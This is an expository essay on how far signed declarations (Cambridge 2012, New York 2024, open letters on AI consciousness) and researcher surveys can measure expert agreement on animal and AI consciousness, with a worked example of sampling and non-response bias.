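# Signed declarations and researcher surveys as measures of expert agreement on animal and AI consciousness

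## What declarations and surveys measure

Researchers disagree about which animals are conscious and whether an AI system could be. Writers reporting what experts think as a group have drawn on two kinds of evidence, signed declarations and surveys. A signed declaration is a fixed text that people endorse by adding their names, with no way to record disagreement. In a survey, many researchers answer the same questions, and all their answers are counted, including the negative ones.

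Declarations and surveys can give very different impressions of expert agreement. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) reports that 536 scientists and philosophers had signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a short statement that Birch and two colleagues launched in April 2024. Its signatories hold that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) gives results from a 2025 survey of people attending two conferences on consciousness. When asked which kinds of creature have conscious members, 48% of respondents ticked "flies".

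Inferring what experts think from either the 536 signatures or the 48% survey result takes several steps, each of which can go wrong. The signatures count people who said yes, with no matching figure for those who would have said no, so they don't establish a consensus, although some readers took them that way. Quanta Magazine (2024) wrote of "a new consensus", and York University, where one of the organisers teaches, announced a growing scientific consensus that many animals, including insects, are "likely conscious", a stronger claim about insects than anyone had signed. The 48% is 119 of the 247 people who answered, from 1,135 conference registrations, so it doesn't establish that the field is evenly split.

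### Why anyone cites opinion on this question

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers begin their questions with this definition, and the organisers of the New York Declaration meant the same thing. The definition needs stating because scientists also use the word in other senses. The review *Illuminating consciousness* uses it mainly for the experience of wakefulness or the recognition of stimuli. Flies recognise stimuli on almost any account, so a respondent who took consciousness to mean recognising stimuli could tick "flies" without having any view on whether flies have subjective experience.

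There is no agreed test for subjective experience. Outside observers cannot inspect it directly, as *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* points out, so researchers rely on self-reports, behaviour and brain measurements that they presume accompany it. Flies cannot give self-reports, and the evidence from behaviour and brain measurements is contested. In The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (2024), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objected that the field has no agreed neural signatures of phenomenal consciousness and that behaviour can mislead. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field yet avoid obstacles there. Without a measurement that both sides accept, people ask what experts believe instead.

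Knowing how many experts agree is useful to regulators and courts. The New York signatories call it irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness in decisions that affect an animal, and a regulator who hears this will want to know how many competent people agree. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) note in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that the Frye standard, an American test for admitting scientific evidence, refers explicitly to "general acceptance" by the scientific community.

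How united the field looks also has consequences for the people working in it, including for their funding. *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities* (Bradford, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that still has to defend its validity to other scientists, partly because its subject is first-person experience. Lau mentions reports that public statements about fish sentience have made research funding harder to get.

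Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers observe that writers often use a view's popularity to justify considering it and setting others aside. In one such case, an influential 2023 article on infants presented the range of opinion as running from the view that consciousness might begin in late pregnancy to the view that it is unlikely to begin much before the first birthday. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 44% of respondents chose late pregnancy, 6% chose six months after birth or later, and 13% chose a point earlier in pregnancy, which is outside the article's range.

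### Four things "agreement" can mean

In the simplest sense, agreement is the fraction of a group that accepts a claim. The 48% is a figure of this kind. Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because the question about flies had no "agnostic" box, so a blank may mean "no" or "I don't know".

Agreement can also mean strength of belief, which philosophers call credence and measure from 0 to 1. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers told respondents to mark any answer they leaned toward, so people with credences of 0.55 and 0.99 would tick the same box. Vickers and colleagues asked scientists whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That scale separates firm believers from lukewarm ones, but the headline figure of 93.2% combines the top two points and so hides the difference. The New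 York Declaration's phrase "realistic possibility" sets a much lower bar than leaning toward a claim. It means a chance high enough to take seriously, with no number specified. A researcher whose credence in fly consciousness is 0.2 could consistently sign the declaration and leave the survey's box for flies blank, so the two figures at the start need not conflict.

A lack of public objection, from which people sometimes infer agreement, is weak evidence of it, since objecting publicly takes time and most researchers have other work to do. The New York Declaration, in any case, did draw public objections. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reported active and sometimes heated debate at the launch, partly about whether releasing such a statement was wise. Lau, in The Transmitter, could not tell what the declaration's "wide agreement" referred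 to, given well-known sceptics such as the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who doubts consciousness even in rodents. Birch also lists neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who remain unconvinced.

A signature directly records willingness to endorse a whole text. The New York text makes three claims: that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, that there is a realistic possibility of it in the remaining vertebrates and many invertebrates, and that ignoring such a possibility is irresponsible. A zoologist who accepts the two scientific claims but thinks scientists should keep out of ethics cannot endorse only those two. Someone moved mainly by the ethical claim can sign with a rather vague view of insects. Kristin Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, explained that she and her fellow organisers chose a declaration over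 a review paper because a review reflects only its authors' views, whereas a declaration could show broad agreement. The declaration shows that several hundred people were willing to endorse its claims, but not whether they are most of the field or a small part of it, because a list of signatories doesn't show how many researchers did not sign.

### An invented example with 1,000 researchers

Suppose there are 1,000 consciousness researchers in the world, and 400 of them think flies are conscious. These 1,000 are the target population, the group whose opinion someone wants to measure. The true figure is 40%, but the person running the survey does not know that.

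She has no list of all 1,000 researchers, so she uses the membership list of a learned society, which has 800 names. This is her sampling frame, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) defines as the list of units from which the sample comes. The 200 researchers who never joined the society happen to be more sceptical, and only 50 of them think flies are conscious. Among the 800 members, 350 think so, which is 44%, compared with 40% of all 1,000. Her list has therefore introduced a small error before she contacts anyone.

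She invites all 800, and 300 answer, a response rate of 37.5%. But people who believe in fly consciousness find the survey more interesting, so 60% of them answer, compared with 20% of the others.

| Group | Flies are conscious | Flies are not | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers (target population) | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Society members (sampling frame) | 350 | 450 | 44% |
| Members who answer | 210 | 90 | 70% |

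She reports that 70% of consciousness researchers think flies are conscious. Most of the error is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do not.

She could not have detected the problem from the response rate. If both camps had replied at the same rate of 37.5%, she would still have had 300 answers, but the result would have been close to 44%. According to AAPOR's *Standard Definitions*, the response rate alone cannot establish whether a survey contains non-response error, or how much. A very high rate does limit the error, since 40 silent members out of 800 could change the result by only a few points, but surveys of scientists rarely get near that rate. Vickers and colleagues received answers from 33.9% of the 20,085 scientists they invited and considered this high, with some reason, as the comparable surveys they list had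 rates between 7% and 25%. They also point out that sampling happens twice, when the surveyor decides whom to invite and when each invited person decides whether to answer, and that bias can enter both times. In their own survey, agreement fell from 95.2% at the halfway point to 93.2% by the close, after most of the scientists had been sent a reminder. The drop is small, but it suggests that people who answer late hold somewhat different views from people who answer at once, and people who never answer may differ more.

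Now suppose she posts a link on social media instead, and 300 people fill in the form. This is an opt-in survey, which anyone who sees the link can choose to answer. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so she can't calculate a response rate, and some of the 300 may not belong to the 1,000. Michel, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, collected 249 answers in roughly this way and acknowledged that the response rate was difficult to assess and that there was a risk of selection bias. AAPOR's disclosure rules distinguish such samples from probability samples, in which every potential participant has a known, non-zero chance of selection from a known frame.

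### Who counts as an expert on consciousness

The example assumed 1,000 researchers, but the real field has no licence or register of members, so each project has decided for itself who counts as an expert. Michel and colleagues counted anyone who had published more than five papers on consciousness or had attended a meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), the field's professional society, and 43% of their respondents qualified. *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* invited signatures from people with "relevant expertise" and gave a graduate education in science, philosophy or policy as an example. Read literally, that admits a very large number of people who have never studied an animal or a theory of consciousness. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers invited everyone registered at their two conferences, and a fifth of those who answered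 had written about neither infants nor consciousness.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the question spans several disciplines. Whether flies are conscious depends partly on what goes on inside a fly, which insect researchers know best, and partly on what consciousness requires, which philosophers and neuroscientists who study human perception debate. AI researchers know best what goes on inside an AI system, but most of them have no training in what consciousness requires. Vickers and colleagues say that how broad a group to survey depends on how much a question mixes disciplines in this way. They are wary of surveying only "true experts", because that label has been used to exclude important voices from scientific debates, and they worry that a handful of specialists may be an echo chamber.

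Surveying a broader group also has a drawback, because non-experts' answers may partly reflect media coverage. When Michel and colleagues asked which theory of consciousness was most promising, respondents overall favoured global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Non-experts favoured integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole. The researchers suspected that heavy promotion in the popular media contributed to this preference.

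The mix of disciplines also depends on where the surveyor recruits respondents. At Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's New York conference, 51% of respondents were philosophers and 9% were neuroscientists, compared with 16% and 45% at the ASSC meeting. This could slightly affect the result on fish, since 81% of the philosophers and 68% of the neuroscientists said that some fish are conscious. At those rates, about 77% of a group with three philosophers to every neuroscientist would say so, compared with about 71% if the ratio were reversed. The two disciplines barely differed on flies, at 46% and 45%, and with so few respondents the gap on fish may be due to chance.

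These figures cannot show how the results would change if a survey included many more people who study animal behaviour or who build AI systems. The questionnaire had no separate category for either group. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022), by Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, also recruited its 166 researchers at ASSC meetings, in 2018 and 2019. Attendees of that society's conferences have come to stand in for the whole field, though many researchers who work on fish or insects may never go to one.

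A representative sample is one whose answers match those of the target population within a known margin of error. To claim one, a surveyor needs a defensible definition of the population, a sampling frame that covers it, and either answers from nearly everyone or good grounds for thinking that people who did not answer resemble those who did. Anyone who cites the existing surveys has to check them against this ideal. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers do not claim that their sample is representative. They describe their respondents as a relatively small, self-selected group of mostly Western academics who go to conferences, and they warn against assuming that the results hold for anyone else.

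## Signed declarations on animal and AI consciousness

A few researchers wrote each of the signed declarations on consciousness and then collected the names of people who agreed with it. None of them began with a list of the people whose opinion the declaration was meant to represent. The Cambridge signatories signed a confident statement about brains at the end of a conference, and it is hard to find out who most of them were. The New York organisers wrote a much more cautious statement, kept it open for signature and published every name.

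### The Cambridge Declaration of 2012

Philip Low wrote *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012) for a conference in memory of Francis Crick. He edited it with Jaak Panksepp, Diana Reiss, David Edelman, Bruno van Swinderen and Christof Koch. Low, Edelman and Koch proclaimed it at Churchill College, Cambridge, on 7 July 2012. The conference participants signed it that evening at the Hotel du Vin. Stephen Hawking attended the signing, and *60 Minutes* filmed it.

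Most of the text is a list of findings. Stimulating the same deep brain regions produces similar emotional behaviour in humans and other animals. Young humans and animals without a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, keep these responses. Drugs that change conscious behaviour in humans can disturb animals' behaviour in similar ways. In a separate paragraph on birds, the signatories credited African grey parrots with "near human-like levels of consciousness" and cited magpies' performance in mirror tests of self-recognition.

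Only mammals have a neocortex, so if consciousness required one, birds and octopuses could not be conscious. The formal statement that follows the findings therefore begins with the claim that lacking a neocortex "does not appear to preclude" emotional experience. Its conclusion is that humans share "the neurological substrates that generate consciousness" with all other mammals, all birds, and many other creatures, including octopuses.

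That claim is about brain mechanisms. It supports a conclusion about subjective experience only if the signatories identified the right mechanisms, which is one of the main things theorists of consciousness disagree about. The text also doesn't define consciousness. It refers variously to emotional states, awareness, attentiveness and "intentional behaviors", so a participant who meant wakeful responsiveness could have signed alongside one who meant subjective experience without either noticing the difference.

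Low and his co-editors introduced the declaration's findings as things that "can be stated unequivocally", but rested its conclusion on "the weight of evidence", a weaker standard. The only finding about octopuses is that the brain circuits behind attentiveness, sleep and decision-making seem to date back to early invertebrates. The same sentence covers insects, but the conclusion includes octopuses and omits insects. The declaration never mentions fish, reptiles or amphibians.

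Nobody seems to have published a full list of the people who signed the Cambridge Declaration. The text names its writer and editors but not its signatories, and Animal Equality, a campaigning group, names only a few, including Koch. In a report on which beings matter morally, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that, as far as he could tell, perhaps 15 people signed. The participants signed on the night. There was no later round of signing, and the text doesn't explain how others could add their names. Anyone who cites the declaration as expert opinion is therefore citing an unknown, probably small, number of people who all attended the same conference.

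### How the New York Declaration was written

The New York Declaration is an open-signature declaration, meaning that anyone who meets a stated condition may sign it after its launch. It began in the autumn of 2023 with conversations between Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, an environmental scientist and philosopher at New York University. In Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), Sebo said that many people had long accepted that mammals and birds are conscious or very likely to be, but had paid less attention to other vertebrates and especially to invertebrates. He said the declaration points to "where we think the field is now and where the field is headed".

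Andrews says the three of them met with 39 scholars, including neuroscientists, philosophers and animal cognition researchers, and "hammered out" the text. Quanta Magazine reports that the three drafted a statement and circulated it among colleagues for endorsement. These may be two stages of the same process, but it is unclear how much of the text the 39 scholars could change. Neither account mentions anyone who read a draft and declined to sign.

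Andrews wrote that the organisers thought it was time to ask whether there was a scientific consensus about these animals. Their procedure could hardly have shown that there was none. If the scholars had disagreed, the organisers could have softened the wording until everyone accepted it, approached other people, or dropped the project, and none of these would have produced a declaration of disagreement. The procedure did show that specialists on bats, reptiles, octopuses and bees, together with prominent researchers on human consciousness such as Koch and Anil Seth, could all accept the same wording about insects.

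The organisers launched the declaration on 19 April 2024 at a one-day conference. New York University's published programme lists sessions on method, vertebrates, invertebrates and public policy, and the university billed the event as covering points of disagreement as well as agreement. All 12 speakers and moderators on the programme signed the declaration. So did Edelman, Koch, Reiss and van Swinderen, four of the six people who had written or edited the Cambridge text. Because the two declarations partly represent the views of the same people, they shouldn't count as independent evidence of what researchers think.

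### What its signatories claim

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2024), published with a list of signatories, contains three numbered claims. They follow the sentence "While much uncertainty remains, some points of wide agreement have emerged." This is a claim about researchers, and anyone who signs endorses it along with the claims about animals. Someone who believes that insects may well be conscious, but that most scientists would deny it, would therefore have a reason not to sign.

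**Mammals and birds.** The signatories hold that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. The organisers explained in *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) that this phrase means many lines of evidence point the same way without being conclusive. They thought it wrong to talk of "proof" while researchers still dispute what consciousness is. They understood subjective experience to require more than detecting a stimulus, but not language or reasoning.

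Their evidence on birds includes a 2020 experiment in which Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal with head gestures whether they had seen a light. The researchers showed the crows a bright light, a dim one or nothing, and the crows sometimes got it wrong, especially when the light was dim. Activity in a brain region associated with advanced cognition matched what the crow reported seeing rather than what the researchers had shown it. Scientists look for the neural basis of conscious vision in humans in much the same way. A sceptic can answer that a trained gesture is a learned response like any other, and that calling it a report already assumes there is an experience to report.

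The signatories claim "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in other vertebrates (reptiles, amphibians and fishes) and in many invertebrates, including at minimum cephalopod molluscs such as octopuses, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and insects. In the background document, the organisers explain "realistic possibility" as a chance high enough to justify further research and serious consideration of the animals' welfare.

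Deciding whether the phrase applies is therefore partly a practical judgement. The chance of consciousness needed to justify research depends on what the research costs and how bad it would be to neglect a conscious animal, and two people can disagree about those while agreeing about the biology. The words "at least" also set only a minimum, so the declaration can be signed both by someone who is nearly certain that octopuses are conscious and by someone who thinks it just likely enough to be worth investigating.

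The evidence varies a lot between animals. For octopuses, the organisers describe a 2021 experiment by Robyn Crook, who let each octopus choose between two chambers, then injected some with acetic acid in the chamber they preferred. Those octopuses came to avoid that chamber, while octopuses injected with harmless saline did not. Crook then gave the acid-injected octopuses a local anaesthetic in the chamber they had originally liked less, and they developed a lasting preference for it. The organisers argue that if a rat behaved this way, we would infer that the acid hurt and the anaesthetic relieved the pain. The evidence they offer for fruit flies is weaker. Flies have an active and a quiet form of sleep, and isolation from other flies disrupts their sleep.

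None of the ten examples in the background document concerns an amphibian, although the claim covers all amphibians. Anna Wilkinson of the University of Lincoln did speak about amphibians at the launch, where she also made an evolutionary argument about reptiles that The Hill reported. If mammals and birds are both conscious, then either consciousness evolved separately in each lineage or both inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case reptiles are probably conscious too. The argument depends on how strong the case for a common origin is, and the Cambridge signatories had described birds as "a striking case of parallel evolution of consciousness", which means separate evolution. Four of the Cambridge text's editors have since signed the New York declaration. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think separate evolution likely and still consider reptile consciousness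 a realistic possibility, but they show how much signatories can disagree about the reasons for calling it a "realistic possibility".

The organisers also planned a detailed scientific appendix, which the contributors would write after the conference. People who signed in the first weeks endorsed the conclusion before the contributors had written up the evidence in full.

The signatories say that when there is a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious, it is "irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal". They add that we should consider welfare risks and let the evidence guide our response. This is a fairly modest demand, since a government could meet it by weighing the welfare of farmed octopuses and then permitting the farm. In a background document, the organisers point out that the declaration makes no specific policy recommendations and that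 signatories hold a wide range of moral and political views. However, they also write there that policymakers should take "reasonable steps to mitigate welfare risks" for all vertebrates and many invertebrates. That sentence calls for action as well as consideration, and the signatories did not sign it.

At the launch, Birch said that the declaration was "not a work of advocacy" and that it described the state of the science as fairly as the organisers could. This reasonably describes the claims about which animals may be conscious, but not the ethical claim, since no experiment could show that ignoring something is irresponsible. The organisers also said they hoped to persuade universities and governments that the field deserves support, and to encourage reflection on animal welfare. Andrews stressed the research. She did not want readers to conclude that insects are obviously conscious,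 and she allowed that further study might show that some of the listed species are not.

### Who could sign, and how many did

Andrews chose a declaration over a review paper because it could show broad agreement, but for that the organisers needed signatories beyond the original group. She invited anyone who agreed and had "an advanced degree or other expertise in this area" to sign by sending their job title from an institutional email address. In the invitation, she mentions agreement with the claims about which animals may be conscious but not with the ethical claim, although the full text appears directly below.

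The number of signatures grew quickly after the launch and then more slowly.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 39 or 40 | Quanta Magazine; background document |
| April 2024, after the launch | more than 280 | The Transmitter |
| November 2024 | 480 | The Transmitter |
| January 2025 | 536 | Birch |
| Undated, the highest count found | 570 | Andrews and colleagues |

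The 570 names probably represent 567 people, because Timothy Pearce, Valeria Mazza and Laura Scherer are each listed twice. The duplicates matter little in themselves, but they suggest the organisers were not checking the list very closely.

The launch group consisted mostly of people who study animal minds or consciousness, with a few specialists in law and policy. The later signatories are more varied. Many are ethologists, veterinary scientists or philosophers, but they also include a professor of English, a business librarian, a zookeeper and a retired physicist, and several work for animal advocacy organisations such as Mercy For Animals. All of them may well meet the loose condition of "an advanced degree or other expertise", but the total of 570 is not a count of experts on consciousness. The rise from 39 to 570 signatories is therefore weaker evidence of specialist opinion than the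 launch group was.

Some people who run opinion surveys have also signed declarations. David Chalmers signed in the launch group and Claudia Passos-Ferreira signed later, and the two then ran the 2025 survey in which 48% of respondents selected "flies". This is not improper, since most people who care enough about the question to run a survey will have a view on it, and the respondents give their own answers.

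### Objections that the New York Declaration went too far

The first recorded objection came at the launch. The Hill reported that a scientist in the front row told Birch he was not sure the declaration was a good idea, because people might think it irresponsibly overstated the evidence. He compared it to review articles that scientists distrust because they suspect the writers picked favourable studies. Birch replied that the text was quite conservative.

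Hakwan Lau made a longer case in The Transmitter that November. He starts with the organisers' choice of the term "phenomenal consciousness", which the philosopher Ned Block introduced to separate experience itself from abilities such as learning and reacting sensibly to a stimulus. On that definition, an experience can be fleeting and have no noticeable effect on what an animal does, which makes it very hard to study even in humans. Someone who glances at a licence plate may be unable to recall all the characters, but can accurately report some of them if a cue tells her which ones to focus on. Even though the subject can talk in this case, researchers disagree about whether she experienced the whole plate.

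Lau argues that the organisers' evidence concerns learning, memory and problem-solving, which are the abilities Block's term was meant to exclude. Those abilities can exist without experience. Besides blindsight, he mentions decapitated insects and even plants, which show some signs of learning.

Lau's article reports Birch's reply, which he gave in correspondence. Birch accepted that experience and flexible behaviour are different concepts, but said they might turn out to be the same thing in practice, or at least closely tied. Lau thinks blindsight has already shown that one can occur without the other.

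Some of the behaviours on the organisers' list clearly can occur without experience in people with brain damage. That doesn't show that all of them can, and the organisers never claimed that any single behaviour settles the matter. They compare the behaviours to symptoms, which make a disease more likely without proving it. The comparison helps only up to a point, because doctors can check a symptom against a blood test or a biopsy to learn how far to trust it, and nobody has an equivalent check for consciousness in a crab. It is therefore hard to say how much more likely the behaviours make consciousness. This is a serious problem for the claim of "strong scientific support", and Lau doubts that the evidence for birds justifies that phrase. It is less of a problem for "realistic possibility", because not knowing how to interpret the evidence is itself a reason to leave the possibility open.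 Lau would like to believe that birds and other mammals are probably conscious, and he directs most of his argument at the stronger phrase.

His other complaint, about the unexplained "wide agreement", is the more damaging one for anyone using the declaration as a measure of opinion.

The many references in the background document are all to studies of animals, not surveys of researchers. The organisers relied on their own knowledge of the field and on the people they had gathered. In January 2025, Birch more carefully called the declaration a "bellwether" of changing attitudes and listed Lau among the reasonable sceptics. It is easier to defend the claim that opinion is changing than the claim that researchers already agree, but a list of names without earlier figures for comparison is not strong evidence for either.

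Lau also blamed the declaration's wording for news coverage suggesting that experts had declared insects conscious. Quanta Magazine's headline suggested this. The article quotes the cautious wording, but it presents the declaration as a new consensus and adds that experts had largely agreed in conversation that these animals "must have consciousness", though signing the declaration did not require that belief. On the same day, Scientific American more accurately described "a coalition of scientists" calling for a rethink.

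### Counter-declarations and an untraced letter

According to Lau, dozens of authors at the time signed an open letter criticising the Cambridge Declaration as premature. No other known source mentions the letter, and Lau gives neither its title nor the name of anyone who signed it. If it exists, it may have had more signatures than the declaration. Until a copy is found, it should not count as evidence of how researchers received the declaration.

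Two other replies are easier to find, and both are partly jokes. The Frankfurt Declaration on the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, sometimes taken for a reply to the New York text, is the work of a single neuroscientist, who professes not to understand the neuroscientific literature on consciousness, and not to know whether animals, humans included, are conscious or whether the question makes sense. The practical worry behind the joke is that if writers use "scientists agree" for a handful of signatures at a conference dinner, readers will trust the phrase less when writers need it for vaccines or climate change.

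Two days after the New York launch, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami wrote a counter-declaration in the same format, dated from "a Viennese café", with himself as the only signatory. In *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Ben-Yami (2024) argues that the New York signatories inherited a confused idea from Descartes, who held that the colours and sounds we perceive are in the mind. Without that idea, he says, they make no claim beyond the obvious one that animals have sensations and can see and hear, which "requires no declaration".

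Ben-Yami's objection is quite different from Lau's. He has no doubt that animals are sentient, and he thinks their sentience demands humane treatment. But the New York organisers use "sentience" to mean phenomenal consciousness, a concept he rejects as incoherent. He is hard to classify in a count of expert opinion because he refuses to sign, yet is more confident than many signatories that animals feel things.

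### Objections that it came too late or did too little

Other critics accepted the claims about animals but still objected to the declaration. Impact Ethics' *The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) asks why the scientists who signed had waited so long, and why so many others might still be hesitating. It argues that the ethical claim is sound but vague, and that it offers nothing new to scientists who take the "3Rs" seriously, because it follows from these principles, which laboratories already profess. The 3Rs, from William Russell and Rex Burch, are to replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that the animals do not suffer needlessly.

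A commentary called *Rethinking animal consciousness research to prioritize well being* raises the question of whether animals' welfare should have to wait for more research on consciousness, which it says the declaration does not address. The organisers hold that a realistic possibility of consciousness is enough to act on, and the background document envisages policymakers acting while the research continues. But more research could itself involve harming animals. In *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the Kimmela Center says that some signatories continue to promote and conduct research that it regards as harmful to animals. Crook, for example, obtained some of the better evidence that octopuses feel pain by injecting them with acid.

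These critics and Lau would all either be missing from the list of signatories or be uncomfortable on it, for nearly opposite reasons. Some researchers who share the Kimmela Center's concerns did sign, but readers cannot tell from the list which ones.

### Open letters on AI consciousness

The New York Declaration does not mention AI. In April 2024, Sebo, one of its organisers, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems at the time were "very unlikely to be conscious", though what he had learned about animal minds made him cautious. The declaration's signatories have not made a collective statement about AI.

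On 26 April 2023, a year before the New York launch, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) published an open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*. AMCS is a community of researchers who build formal models of consciousness. A much better-known letter had recently called for a pause in large AI experiments, but the AMCS signatories took no position on a pause. They asked technology companies, scientists and society at large to speed up research on consciousness so that people could tell whether AI systems are, or can become, conscious.

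The letter did not assert that any AI system was conscious. Its closest statement was that imagining AI systems with feelings, or even human-level consciousness, was "no longer in the realm of science fiction". It did not say that such systems are possible, and elsewhere it treated this as an open question. It made stronger claims on other points, calling it inevitable that AI systems would soon reproduce aspects of the brain's higher-level architecture and citing evidence that existing systems already showed "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or want.

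More than 150 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth, and AMCS no longer accepts new signatures. Many of the signatories work on consciousness and would benefit from the support they were asking for, which makes their signatures hard to interpret as opinions about AI. Even a researcher convinced that no computer could ever be conscious could have signed to get the field funded or to see the question settled. At least 14 people signed both this letter and the New York Declaration, including Seth, Liad Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Naotsugu Tsuchiya.

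The AMCS signatories also said that the scientific literature contained more than 30 models and theories of consciousness. Supporters of different theories were far apart, as became clear in September 2023, when 124 scholars signed a letter calling a leading theory pseudoscience, Scientific American reported in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*.

In 2025, another open letter called for support for principles on responsible research into AI consciousness, proposed in a paper by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas. They argued that conscious AI systems may be possible to build soon, and that an organisation might build one unintentionally. The principles cover the aims and conduct of research, the sharing of knowledge, and what organisations tell the public. Supporting them commits a signatory to caution about a possibility, so someone who thinks current systems are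 almost certainly not conscious could still sign in case they are wrong.

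## Surveys that invited every member of a defined group

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can count dissenters. How useful the count is depends on which group the surveyor invited and how many of its members answered.

Four teams have asked a group whose size they knew at least roughly about animal or AI consciousness. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers by email to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which covers a hundred philosophical questions. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers emailed everyone who had registered for their two conferences in 2025. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed AI researchers by emailing a random sample from a long list of authors. Francken and colleagues advertised their survey around two annual ASSC meetings instead of inviting people individually, and kept only the answers of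 people who said they had attended.

| Survey | Group | How people heard of it | Answers | Share answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francken and colleagues, 2018–19 | People at two ASSC meetings | Social media, flyers, slides in talks | 166 | About 37% of attendees in 2018 and 16% in 2019 |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 7,685 philosophers | Email, up to two reminders | 1,785 | 23% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | Email to 10,550, of which 9,407 arrived | 582 | 6.2% |
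| Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, New York, 2025 | 360 registrants | Email, announcements in sessions | 94 | 26% |
| Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, ASSC, 2025 | 775 registrants | Email, announcements in sessions | 153 | 20% |

Chalmers helped to run three of the four surveys. Jeff Sebo, who co-organised the New York Declaration, worked on the survey of AI researchers, and Anil Seth, who signed the declaration, worked on the ASSC survey of 2018–19. This overlap doesn't change what respondents answered, but it means that a small group chose most of the wording.

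### Who answered

Bourget and Chalmers had the best list of people to invite. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, they tried to include every regular member of every philosophy department that awards a bachelor's degree and has at least four members. Elsewhere they included philosophers in similar departments who had published in English. Their database also held people's publications, so they could compare the 23% who completed the survey with the 77% who did not. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among respondents as in the whole group, while the shares of women and of historians of philosophy were about three-quarters as large.

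The organisers could then reweight the answers so that each gender and specialism counted in proportion to its actual size. The question about which beings are conscious needed a further check, because most people who answered it did so voluntarily. Each respondent had to answer 40 main questions and ten more that the organisers assigned at random from a further 60, which included the consciousness question. Respondents could then carry on with the rest. About 300 people were assigned the consciousness question, and roughly 800 others reached it by choosing to continue.

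Neither correction made much difference. Counting everyone who saw the question, including those who skipped it, 32.4% accepted that some flies are conscious. Among the people who had to answer, the figure was 32.7%, and reweighting by gender and specialism raised it to 34.7%. The figures for fish were 61.3%, 61.8% and 60.2% respectively. This is better evidence about non-response than any of the other surveys provide, but it covers only the characteristics in the database. Adjusting for gender would not reveal whether philosophers who think animal minds are a silly subject are also less likely to answer surveys. Bourget and Chalmers think other biases are likely to remain.

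Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers knew less about the registrants who did not respond to their email. At the same meeting, the ASSC's organisers ran their own survey of attendees' backgrounds and got 477 answers from the 775 people registered. In that larger group, 43% were neuroscientists, 24% psychologists and 11% philosophers. Among the 153 who answered the consciousness survey, the shares were 45%, 27% and 16%. Philosophers were somewhat overrepresented, but the mix of disciplines was otherwise similar. The comparison cannot show whether the neuroscientists who answered had the same views as those who didn't. The announcements may also have affected who answered. The survey was mainly about infants, and the surveyors publicised it in "relevant sessions", so people already interested in the minds of creatures that cannot talk probably heard about it more than once.

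Francken and colleagues received 307 responses. They removed 99 from people who had attended neither meeting, 13 from people who had already taken the survey, and 29 from people who did not study consciousness, which left 166 respondents. Of these, 39% were graduate students and 28% were faculty, similar to the usual make-up of the society's meetings. The researchers call this group a "self-selected convenience sample" and say they have not established that it represents the field.

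They averaged the answers to each of 54 questions and found that the averages of attendees and non-attendees were closely correlated, above 0.9. This offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because it shows that the two groups put the questions in nearly the same order, for example by being more confident about monkeys than about worms. The correlation would be just as high if one group were consistently more generous than the other on every question, and that is the error that matters to someone who wants to know what percentage of the field accepts consciousness in fish.

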